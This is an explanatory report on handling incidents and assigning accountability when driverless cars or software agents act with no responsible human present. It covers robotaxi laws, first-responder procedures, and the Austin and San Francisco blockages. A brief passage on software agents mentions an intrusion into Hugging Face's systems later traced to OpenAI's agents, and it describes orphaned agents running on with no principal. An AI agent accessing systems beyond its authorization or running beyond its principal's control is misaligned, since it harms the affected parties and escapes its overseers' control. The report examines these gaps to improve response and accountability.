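# Incident Response and Accountability When Autonomous Systems Act With No Human Principal Present

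## What changes when no responsible human is present

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out tasks without a person approving each action. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the most familiar kind, and software agents, which use an AI model to operate computers and online accounts, are a newer one. Incident response is the work of containing the harm when such a system goes wrong, which includes securing the system, reaching whoever runs it and preserving the evidence. Accountability comes later and concerns who must explain what happened, who pays and who is penalized.

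Incident response and accountability have long depended on a person at the scene. Traffic law best shows the extent of this dependence, because legislators listed each thing a driver must do after a crash.

### The driver's jobs

Section 20002 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver whose crash damages only property to stop immediately at the nearest place that will not impede traffic, and to show a license and registration on request. If the crash injures or kills someone, section 20003 instead requires the driver to give their name, address, registration number and the vehicle owner's details to the person struck and any officer present. The driver must also help the injured, arranging transport to a hospital if necessary. The California Department of Motor Vehicles also tells drivers to call 911 and show proof of insurance. A driver without proof of insurance receives a citation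 and a fine.

A driver also does other, more ordinary jobs. An officer can wave the driver back from a fire hose, or ask what happened, and get a response within seconds. An injured party can also find and sue the driver.

These jobs still need doing when the driver's seat is empty, so legislators have had to assign each one to somebody else. California's current rules, adopted in April 2026, are in the state DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* and the North Carolina General Assembly's *Regulation of fully autonomous vehicles* address many of the same issues, but often resolve them differently.

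| The driver's job | California | Texas | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an officer's directions | Manufacturer's remote staff must be able to immobilize the car, move it as directed or let the official move it | Company files a plan showing responders how to reach a fleet support specialist | Car stays at a reportable crash until an officer authorizes its removal |
| Hand over details after a crash | Car displays or transfers the owner's or operator's information | The car, a person acting on its behalf, or any human driver in it | Car stays until the other parties have its registration and insurance details |
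| Accept a citation | Manufacturer, through a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" | Owner, or the company that holds the state's authorization | Registered owner |
| Carry insurance | Manufacturer proves it can pay judgments; the owner's own duty remains | Car needs liability coverage or self-insurance | Car needs a liability policy |

Some of these transfers leave unclear who has to act. Texas assigns the duties after a collision to the car itself, "a person on behalf of" it, or a human driver, without specifying who in particular must act when nobody is inside. North Carolina similarly lets either the vehicle or its operator call the police and medical help. Other transfers leave out penalties. A human who collects enough traffic tickets pays fines and can lose a license, but California has set no penalty for the notice that replaces the ticket, according to the California State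 Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). With no driver to explain a crash, remote staff can describe the car's situation, but much of the evidence is in a recorder that must keep at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data, and someone has to extract it afterwards.

British law reformers divided the driver's role more systematically. Under the reforms in the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, a person in the driving seat keeps duties such as insurance and children's seat belts. The company that had the vehicle authorized answers to a regulator for how it drives. If nobody is in the seat, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

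### One trip, one company or four

A driverless car can involve several parties. The principal is the person or organization that the car acts for and that has the authority to direct or stop it. The owner holds title to the car, and the operator runs it day to day. The manufacturer makes the vehicle or its automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that does the driving. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also defines a company that installs such a system in a car someone else built as a manufacturer.

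In the simplest arrangement for a robotaxi booked through an app, one company developed the driving system, owns the car, runs the fleet and sells the ride, so an officer needs to contact only that company. But Texas also lets a ride company send out cars that another firm operates under contract. The app company might take the fare while a fleet company holds the state authorization and employs the remote staff, a leasing company holds title, and a fourth firm supplies the driving system. If that car ran a red light, Texas would cite the fleet company, North Carolina would cite the leasing company, and California would cite the firm behind the driving system.

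The passenger in a driverless car is a poor candidate for principal, despite choosing the destination. California defines a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle. The company running the fleet usually has the authority to direct or stop the car for the rest of the day.

"Operator" has two meanings in Texas. Under the Texas statute, the automated driving system is the operator whenever it is engaged. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *SB 2807 LE Handout*, written for police, uses the word for the person or entity that causes the system to engage. An officer who wants a decision from a human needs to reach the operator in the handout's sense.

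### What the car can do alone, and who can help it

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over if the system prompts them to or fails. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis with an empty driver's seat, nobody needs to watch the road or stand ready, because the system also handles its own failures. A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, hours, weather and road types its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no such limits.

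Driving here means what engineers call the dynamic driving task, which covers steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and reacting to the surroundings, but not choosing the destination. If a fault prevents the system from performing this task, or the car leaves its design domain, the system should bring the car to a minimal risk condition. California defines that as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

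That definition covers crashes but not obstruction. A human driver has to stop and also get out of the way. A car that halts in a traffic lane may have stopped without getting out of the way, and it can hold up an ambulance, as one did in Austin, Texas. California requires manufacturers to describe how a failing car will move clear of active lanes, but only "to the extent practicable". If the car stays in the lane until a person retrieves or drives it, the state classifies the event as a vehicle immobilization, which the company must report.

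People elsewhere can sometimes get a stopped car moving again, and California divides them into remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes, accelerates or shifts gear in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, or alerts it to fall back to a minimal risk condition, while the automated system continues to drive.

According to *Advice, not control* (2026), published by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, its remote assistants answer requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their advice. They do not watch cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. A US-based team deals with emergency responders and the steps after a collision. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour,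 the company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The boundary of remote driving is less clear in practice than in the regulations. Waymo told the senator that some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a travel lane, but that they had never done so outside training (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Waymo does not count this as remote driving. Whether a regulator would agree may depend on how much of the movement the human controls.

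Remote assistants can also cause harm by giving bad advice. All seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous guidance. But the office's report cites federal accident investigators' finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. No one remotely braked or steered the car, but an investigator who looked only at the software would miss the assistant's part in the event.

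### Four kinds of absence

An empty driver's seat means only that nobody responsible is in the car. How much that matters depends on where the responsible person is, and there are four possibilities:

- Off the scene but reachable. Someone with the knowledge and authority to act answers in time to help. California's rules aim at this. Remote staff must pick up the emergency line within 30 seconds, know the car's situation and be able to immobilize it or get it moved.
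- Reachable too slowly. The right person exists and responders know whom to call, but the answer comes after the harm. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo left one call from the city's dispatchers on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly.
- Unidentified. A principal exists, but the people dealing with the incident do not know who it is. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*.
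- Nonexistent. Nobody any longer directs the system or answers for it. A person might set an agent running on a server paid for a year ahead and die a month later. An agent left running like this is an orphaned agent.

How quickly a human must be reachable depends on what the delay puts at risk. A ten-minute wait does little harm when a car has stopped badly on a quiet street, but someone may die if the car is blocking an ambulance. Even if a call-center worker answers at once, an officer at the scene is in about the same position as if no one had answered when the worker cannot see the car or order it to move.

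When no one responds on behalf of an autonomous system, a responder can't tell at first whether its principal is unidentified or doesn't exist. The responder can't safely assume that the owner is gone, and can't wait indefinitely for one who may never appear. With robotaxis, the usual problem is delay rather than identifying the owner, because they carry license plates and run under state permits.

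Advance arrangements can cover some of the driver's jobs even in the last kind of absence. California lets a manufacturer meet its financial duty with a surety bond, under which another company pays a final judgment that the manufacturer fails to pay. A bond can cover the payment, but someone who understands the machine and can decide what it should do next still has to be available when the call comes.

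### What a software agent is made of

A software agent has three basic parts: an AI model, a program that acts on the model's output, and credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that give access to accounts and services. Perez describes larger systems that also include sensors, cloud infrastructure and human users, with control divided among many actors.

The model produces output, most often text. Suppose a company sets an agent to clear old files out of its online storage. The program sends the model the instruction and a list of folders. The model returns a request to delete one of them, in a format the program can read. The folder is still intact at this point, because the request is only a string of characters until a program acts on it. The program reads the request, applies whatever checks its author built in, attaches the credential for the storage account and sends the command. The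 storage service confirms that the credential is valid and deletes the folder. The program then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next request, and the cycle repeats.

After the first instruction, nothing in this loop requires the principal. The agent continues as long as the program runs, the model responds and the credentials work, even if the principal is asleep, has left the company or has died.

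The parts may also belong to different parties, as a robotaxi's can. The operator is whoever started the agent, and may be running it for a client who is the principal. The model's developer is the closest equivalent to a manufacturer, but somebody else may have written the program, a hosting company may own the machine it runs on, and each account has an issuer that can revoke the credential. Each party can interrupt something, but a single interruption may not stop the whole system, whereas a robotaxi is one object in one place that a tow truck can remove. Revoking the storage credential would save the remaining folders, but the program could still use any other account it can open. Shutting down the program would end that loop but would not stop a second copy on another machine.

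## Securing a driverless vehicle at an emergency scene

Before a tow truck removes a robotaxi, the first police officer, firefighter or paramedic to arrive has to make sure that it will not drive off while people work around it. Their instructions are in the company's first responder interaction plan, which covers how to approach, disable and move its vehicles. California and Texas both require such a plan.

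Each company writes its own plan. In February 2026, *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a web page of the Texas Department of Public Safety, listed 18 plans from 16 companies. Torc had one plan for its 2023 vehicles and another for later ones.

### The steps for one car

The steps below follow Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its electric Jaguar I-PACE. Waymo wrote the guide for trained responders and publishes a separate version for California.

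1. Identify the company and the car. A Waymo Jaguar is white, with sensors on the roof and the company's name on the side. Note the license plate, the vehicle's number and the location, because the hotline staff will ask for them.
2. Approach as though the car could move. It can roll even when it is not driving itself, so chock the wheels.
3. Check whether it can still drive itself. It will not do so if an airbag has deployed, a door is open, the car is in Park or the parking brake is on. From the driver's side, a responder can see a "P" on the instrument display.
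4. Speak to Waymo. Call the hotline, scan the QR code on a front side window, or press a disengage button on the steering wheel to get a call from staff. They can confirm that the car will stay stopped.
5. Immobilize it. Open a door, and keep at least one open until the car is off or someone has cut its 12-volt supply.
6. Look for passengers through the windows, and ask Waymo if anyone is inside. Staff can unlock the doors remotely. If someone needs to get in or let air in at once, break a window.
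7. Isolate the electrical supply. The power button works only after Waymo has disabled autonomous mode. If the button fails, open the hood, trunk and doors, then cut the two 12-volt cables shown in the guide. A key under the rear seat disconnects the high-voltage battery.
8. Move the car. Once Waymo's staff authorize manual mode, which may involve an identity check, a responder can drive it. Otherwise, it should leave on a flatbed truck.

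The last two steps can conflict. The Jaguar needs its 12-volt supply to shift out of Park, so a crew that cuts the cables first can no longer drive the car away. An officer who only wants to clear the lane should leave the power on, but a crew cutting a passenger out of a wreck has good reason to disconnect it.

### Where other companies' cars differ

Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) covers a Model Y, which many people drive themselves, so responders have to look for gold "Robotaxi" lettering. The vehicle in Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) is easier to recognize because it has no steering wheel and its front and rear look identical.

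| | Waymo Jaguar | Tesla Model Y | Zoox robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that automated driving is off | Gears or power button respond to a person | Hazard lights flash at about twice the usual speed; "SELF-DRIVING" is absent from the screen | Service bay lights are off, orange or purple, not green |
| Keeping it still | Open a door | Surround the car, chock its wheels, then open a door or unbuckle a passenger's seat belt | Call Zoox, whose staff alone can turn automated driving off, and chock the wheels |
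| Reaching passengers | Staff unlock doors, or responders break a window | Doors unlock after a crash; responders can also break a front window and pull the release inside | Press the door button, or break the glass and pull the emergency handle |
| Cutting the power | Two 12-volt cables, and a key under the rear seat | Cut a section from the "first responder loop" of wiring, then the battery's negative cables | High-voltage system disconnects itself within five seconds if an airbag deploys |
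| Moving it | Responder drives after Waymo approves | Tesla moves it remotely, or responder drives after showing identification to the car's camera | It moves under its own power if it can; otherwise crews tow it or push it |

The same signal can mean different things on different vehicles. On a Tesla, rapidly flashing hazard lights normally mean automated driving is off. A Waymo car also flashes its hazard lights when it has pulled over or stood still for a long time, but it may still be in autonomous mode. Zoox uses green to show that a vehicle is driving itself, but an officer might well think green means the vehicle is safe to approach. A California law passed in October 2025 allows but does not require companies to fit turquoise lamps that show when automated driving is on.

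Tesla does not want responders to rely on the lights alone. It tells them to approach cautiously until the car is fully shut off and a company representative has given the all clear. If they cannot reach Tesla, its guidance is to "cage" the car before touching it, by blocking it in front, behind and at the sides with something its cameras can see.

Towing also depends on the company. A Tesla's rear motor generates power when the wheels spin, and in rare cases the heat can start a fire. Tesla therefore asks responders to have its staff enable Tow Mode, which lets the wheels turn slowly for a short distance. If nobody can enable it, the tow crew needs dollies or skates to keep the tires from turning. With Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which now serves parts of Austin, responders may have to push the car and turn its front wheels by hand, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push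 Tesla’s Cybercabs*.

Remote staff can sometimes do more than give permission. Zoox warns that fighting a battery fire may take up to 40,000 gallons of water, and its remote operators can read the battery's diagnostics while a crew fights the fire. Zoox also asks responders to deal with those operators rather than the passengers.

### What California makes companies explain

California has required interaction plans since 2018, but its April 2026 rules demand much more detail. According to the California State Assembly, a plan must now cover:

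- the places and conditions in which the vehicle operates
- the remote staff who support it
- the emergency telephone number, and how to use the vehicle's two-way voice link
- the vehicle's appearance, with pictures or another way to identify it
- how to approach it safely and tell whether it is driving itself
- how to immobilize it, if it has an override system
- where to find the registration, permit and proof of insurance
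- where its electrical power comes from and how to disconnect it
- how to drive it or remove it from the road, with or without the remote staff's help

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds the manufacturer's address to the plan, so that an officer who could not stop a car can mail the company a notice of noncompliance. Companies must also review the plan and issue a new version at least once a year. The DMV had proposed quarterly reviews, but companies objected that responders would lose track of which version was current.

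An override system is equipment in the vehicle that lets a person who is physically present move it. Under section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a company whose vehicles have an override must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency. The override must let them immobilize the vehicle completely or move it, and the company must train them. These duties took effect on July 1, 2026. Waymo's manual mode and the control that Tesla grants after checking a badge both appear to fit the definition.

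California does not require every driverless vehicle to have an override. The California DMV limited the requirement after makers of vehicles without manual controls said they could not comply. Companies also argued that only federal regulators could set requirements for vehicle equipment. If a vehicle has no override, responders depend on its remote staff.

State legislators have tried to go further. The June 2026 version of Senator Dave Cortese's bill required an override in every commercial driverless vehicle, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1246*. It also gave companies five minutes to clear certain obstructions if the car could still drive, or 30 minutes if it needed towing or field staff. The bill text on CalMatters includes a separate duty, involving remote staff, for vehicles without manual controls. The legislature passed the bill and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom,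 according to Cortese's office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Who should be able to take the wheel

Anyone can stop a Waymo or Tesla robotaxi by opening a door, but only a person the company approves can drive it. This works well when the danger is that the car will move, but less well when the car is blocking an ambulance, because the responder then needs the company's approval to drive it out of the way.

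Speed is the main reason to give responders direct control. Every confirmation requires a working connection and a free member of staff, and the 53-minute hold in San Francisco shows how long the wait can be. Axios reported that the Austin Fire Department has told Zoox that it needs control of the company's vehicles in an emergency. Those vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so Zoox could probably provide that control only through its remote staff.

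Companies have two good reasons to want a say. First, some warned the California DMV that publishing override instructions could invite misuse, since anyone can read an interaction plan. A thief who followed the same steps as a police officer might drive off with a passenger inside. Second, the car could move suddenly if a responder looking through a window misjudges whether the system is engaged. Remote staff can check this, and Tesla asks responders to wait for that check before any "significant interaction" with the car.

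A brief identity check before someone drives the car seems reasonable, provided that the company answers within California's 30-second limit. It is harder to say what responders should do if the company does not answer. Waymo accepts that they may then move the car by any appropriate means, though it expects this to damage the sensors. Zoox allows them to use push bumpers if its field staff are unavailable. Sensor damage matters little if a patient is waiting, but responders need a suitable vehicle and enough room to push a car. California's statute does not settle whether "access" to an override means access without the company's approval, so it is unclear whether the driver's seat may stay locked until someone answers the phone.

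### Austin, March 1, 2026

The best-documented case began with a mass shooting near a beer garden in downtown Austin, where a gunman killed three people and injured 15. The gunman also died. The sequence below combines testimony reported by the Austin Chronicle with accounts of a bystander's video in the Texas Tribune and Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*.

- 1:58 a.m. The first 911 call comes in.
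- About 2:06 a.m. A Waymo car on its way to pick up a rider stops in the middle of Nueces Street and blocks an ambulance, which takes another route.
- A police car arrives, at a time that none of the accounts gives. The Waymo car is inching forward. An officer gets out and talks to the company through the car's speaker.
- Within a minute and a half of arriving, the officer takes the wheel and drives the car toward a nearby parking garage.
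- Within two minutes of the officer's arrival, the car has moved and the road is clear.
- Minutes later, firefighters find four or five more Waymo cars stacked up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. The cars move only after responders contact Waymo's remote staff.

The reported durations for the first car are compatible. Axios wrote that "at least a minute" passed before the car drove away, and the Texas Tribune gave upper limits of a minute and a half in one passage and two minutes in another. All three durations start when the officer arrived, so none covers the whole obstruction. The car had already been in the road for an unknown time, during which the ambulance crew gave up and turned away.

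Captain Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services, acknowledged that the car briefly interfered with one ambulance's access. She said the officer had followed established protocol and the problem was resolved "without a significant impact to patient care or overall response operations". In April, city officials repeated that the blockage on Nueces Street had not affected care. Neither statement deals specifically with the ambulances that backed up at Guadalupe, where the delay was longer and involved more vehicles.

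The two blockages also show the strengths and limits of the on-scene procedure. It worked quickly on Nueces Street, where one officer dealt with one car. At Guadalupe, responders had several cars to move at once and first tried the method they would use with human drivers.

### Hand signals and hoses

Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told a joint meeting of two Austin city council committees on April 29, 2026, that firefighters and police had waved for several minutes to direct driverless cars at Guadalupe to continue south. The cars stayed where they were through several cycles of the traffic light. Police Lieutenant William White said that his department had noticed the problem in July 2023, and that driverless cars obeyed traffic signals more reliably than officers' directions.

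Waymo says it designed its car to respond to customary instructions from first responders, and Tesla makes a similar claim for clearly visible hand signals. The testimony in Austin suggests that responders cannot count on this at a chaotic scene. If a car freezes there, the officer has to stop directing traffic to make a phone call. Council Member Paige Ellis called that a poor use of police and medical crews' time in an emergency.

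A car can also fail by moving when it should not. In October 2025, Holmes said, a Waymo car entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck on it when the hose filled with pressurized water. A car that froze across a fire station's exit could do more damage by delaying every engine inside. Responders in Austin also complained that Waymo had been slow to keep its cars away from the shooting, and that its eventual exclusion zone was much smaller than the 1,000-foot radius they expected. Federal regulators raised similar failures at emergency scenes in a letter to companies that July, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

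Waymo sent nobody to the April meeting. It told the Austin Chronicle that it had already answered all of the officials' questions about the shooting and had given them a confidential overview that included planned improvements to its emergency procedures. Because the overview is confidential, it is hard for anyone else to judge whether those improvements address the hand signals.

Waymo also says that it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at over 150 agencies. In December 2025 it launched a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices. The course is also open to tow-truck operators and covers how to approach the car, free passengers and disconnect the battery, according to GHSA (2025). Such training probably helped on Nueces Street, where the officer knew to speak to the company and take the wheel.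 But it cannot make a car respond to a raised hand, and attendance figures do not measure how quickly trained responders clear a road.

Preparation also varies between cities. San Antonio's police and firefighters had received training and quick-reference guidance by the time of the Austin shooting, the Texas Tribune reported. Dallas, where Waymo had deployed its cars a week earlier, was still working out its protocols. In California, Culver City Police Department's *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024) referred officers facing an emergency to a copy of Waymo's guidebook in the watch commander's office.

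## Reaching the company when vehicles stall or nobody answers

Most on-scene procedures for robotaxis include a call to the company. The call is useless if nobody answers or if the person who answers cannot get the car moved.

### A grass fire near Redwood City

On August 30, 2025, a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280, near Redwood City, California. The fire jumped the highway and closed it in both directions, according to The Almanac, a local news outlet. Highway Patrol officers led stranded drivers back the wrong way along the road to an exit. A Waymo robotaxi carrying a passenger was also stranded and could not turn around.

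One of Waymo's remote assistance workers called 911 and asked for officers to drive the car away. *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (The Verge Today, 2026) quotes a recording of the call that TechCrunch obtained. An officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office.

A faster hotline would probably not have helped much, because Waymo already knew about the car and was on the phone with the authorities. Its remote staff could not make the car do what the officers were asking human drivers to do, and Waymo had nobody at the scene who could drive it.

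### The San Francisco blackout

At about 1:04 p.m. on Saturday, December 20, 2025, an electrical arc started a fire at a San Francisco substation owned by the utility PG&E. In Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), engineers hired by PG&E concluded that an insulating board had most likely failed, probably in part because of moisture and dirt. More than 120,000 customers lost power, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. PG&E restored power to about 80% of the customers within 13 hours and to the rest over three days.

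Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes the driving system asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the outage also caused a spike in these requests. The company could not answer them all promptly, and some cars sat waiting at intersections.

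Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended rides and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the outage area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Cortese's office and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, confused stops with vehicles when they wrote that about 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, nearly twice the number that had been in the area.

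More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo staff or first responders had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way, so the total may overstate how often the cars blocked traffic. It also doesn't measure how long they did so, because a two-minute pause and a 40-minute obstruction each count as one stop. Waymo has not released the durations.

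*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The true numbers are probably higher, because city staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping.

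Fire department dispatch records identify three emergencies that Waymo cars disrupted:

- The substation fire. The first crew arrived at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units.
- A medical call. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m., and again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.
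- A fire near Grant Avenue. The city told companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to keep their cars away, but a Waymo car blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold 10 minutes later.

The backlog that Waymo described does not explain the first of these, which happened more than two hours before requests surged.

Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, while also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. One of those calls lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Lurie said the company complied.

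The city had needed the mayor to step in before. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo, totaling 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. Calling the chief executive is a poor backup because it works only as long as few people try it.

Waymo has since changed its software so that staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologized and said it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a triage system for urgent problems. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

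### Why many failures at once are different

A small team can support a large fleet if the cars need help at different times. On Nueces Street in Austin, one officer dealt with one car, and Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

In a blackout, hundreds of cars run into the same problem within an hour or two, and the stalled cars hold up others. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, observed in a post for Stanford CIS that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other during the San Francisco outage. Staff may need to free a particular car before the ones behind it can move, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case. The outage also disrupted cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*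 (2025), and a car that is offline cannot receive an answer even if staff are available.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose a company has 10 remote staff, and each request takes one of them four minutes. Together they can handle 2.5 requests a minute. On a normal evening, an average of one request arrives each minute, which keeps an average of four staff busy. Under Erlang C, a standard formula for staffing call centers, about 1% of requests would wait.

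Then the power fails and 200 cars stall at once. Even if no other car needs help, the staff need 200 × 4 ÷ 10 = 80 minutes to deal with them all. The last cars wait 76 minutes before anyone starts on them.

In practice, new requests would keep arriving. If *N* cars are waiting, *s* staff spend *m* minutes on each case, and *a* new requests arrive each minute, the time to clear the backlog is:

*N* ÷ (*s*/*m* − *a*)

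| Situation | Cars waiting at the start | Requests handled per minute | New requests per minute | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new requests | 200 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| New requests at the normal rate | 200 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| New requests at twice the normal rate | 200 | 2.5 | 2 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Normal rate, but each case takes eight minutes | 200 | 1.25 | 1 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
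| Normal rate, with twice the staff | 200 | 5 | 1 | 50 minutes |
| Software halves all requests | 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 50 minutes |

If new requests arrive as fast as the staff can handle them, the backlog never clears. A team with plenty of spare capacity on a normal evening can therefore fail badly when requests double or cases take longer.

Doubling the staff and halving the requests work equally well in this example, but a company can't hire 10 trained people during a blackout. Waymo's main change therefore makes sense, because it updates the software beforehand to cut the number of requests. However, it only helps with the kind of event that the software recognizes.

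Triage could help the most urgent cases without extra staff. With 10 people working on four-minute cases, one becomes free about every 24 seconds. A car blocking an ambulance could get help almost at once if it went to the front of the line. But the staff would have to know which of the 200 cars it was, and the dispatcher who could tell them might be on hold. Some cars also need a person to come and drive them, and that person has to get through the same traffic.

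### The 30-second rule and geofencing

California's 30-second limit for answering the emergency line took effect on July 1, 2026, according to the California Assembly. The line must be free for public agencies, and companies must staff it whenever their driverless cars are on public roads. Each car also needs a two-way voice link that connects an official beside it to remote staff within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must be able to immobilize the car or get it moved. Heavy trucks need the telephone line but not the voice link.

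Meeting the limit for answering calls should not be very expensive. The 31 calls during the blackout took a total of 156 minutes over about five hours, enough to keep one phone line busy about half the time. The calls probably came in bunches, but a few people with no other duties could have answered most of them quickly. Moving the cars takes far more staff, and the rule sets no deadline for that, so a company could answer every call in 10 seconds and still leave a car in the road for an hour.

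Enforcement depends partly on self-certification. The DMV may not renew or reinstate a company's permit, or expand where its vehicles can drive, unless the company certifies that it fully complies.

The same law lets emergency officials send a company an emergency geofencing message, which directs its vehicles to leave or avoid an area. The official identifies the place, for example by address or intersection, and says how long the restriction will initially last. The company then has two minutes to pass the direction on to its fleet. The law sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave the area.

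Geofencing works best early, because it can keep more cars from arriving but can't free one that has already stalled. On Grant Avenue, the city's first message went out as firefighters were being dispatched, and a Waymo car was still blocking the street 21 minutes later. Agencies also have to prepare in advance, because a company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information after an agency gives notice that it wants to use these messages. A city that waits for a disaster to give notice may not have a working channel in time.

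On July 4, 2026, three days after the new rules took effect, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and that others trapped public transit shuttles. Mayor Lurie asked the state to require companies to prove they can handle large events before they deploy.

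Neither account gives answering times, so it is unclear whether Waymo met the 30-second limit or answered faster than in December. Mass stalls continued after the rule began. The causes this time were crowds, traffic and low batteries rather than dark signals, so a software update for blackouts would probably not have prevented them.

### SB 1246 and help at the scene

Conklin (2026), writing for California's association of cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, said that in August 2026 companies still had no legal duty to send anyone to the scene when their cars crashed or blocked a road. SB 1246, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, will create that duty when its provisions take effect on July 1, 2028. The final text that the Assembly passed omits the June version's universal override and fixed deadlines for clearing obstructions.

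| What companies must do from July 2028 | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Have remote staff who can respond immediately to every call or incident, with enough communications capacity for the busiest period they plan for | The company's own estimate of its worst case; cellular network failures outside its control excuse slow responses |
| Immediately send a technician when a car is immobilized, blocks traffic or needs help at the scene, or when an emergency official asks | Enough technicians close by, and roads they can get through |
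| Immediately tell local authorities and 911 dispatchers where affected cars are during a fleetwide failure | Recognizing the failure early and still knowing where the cars are |
| Use remote drivers who are in the United States and have a license valid in California | Whether staff actually drive, because remote assistants are not covered |
| Acknowledge a geofencing message within two minutes | Someone, or some software, monitoring the channel |
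| For commercial cars without manual controls, be able to shift them into neutral, move them as directed or turn them off remotely | A working connection to the car |

The technician is the most important addition, because this person must be authorized to act for the company and able to drive or tow the car. The law sets no arrival time, but the DMV must adopt guidelines by July 2028 that account for traffic, the type of incident and the company's capacity to handle several incidents at once. A technician would not always be faster than a police officer. Near Redwood City, a technician would have had to reach a highway that a fire had closed, while officers were already there.

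With the notice of a fleetwide failure, San Francisco's dispatchers could have learned where the stalled cars were and made fewer calls. The notice applies when shared software, communications, navigation or another shared system immobilizes, or is likely to immobilize, a substantial number of cars. The December blackout would probably qualify, because all the cars relied on the same overloaded remote staff. It is less clear whether a traffic jam after a fireworks show would qualify.

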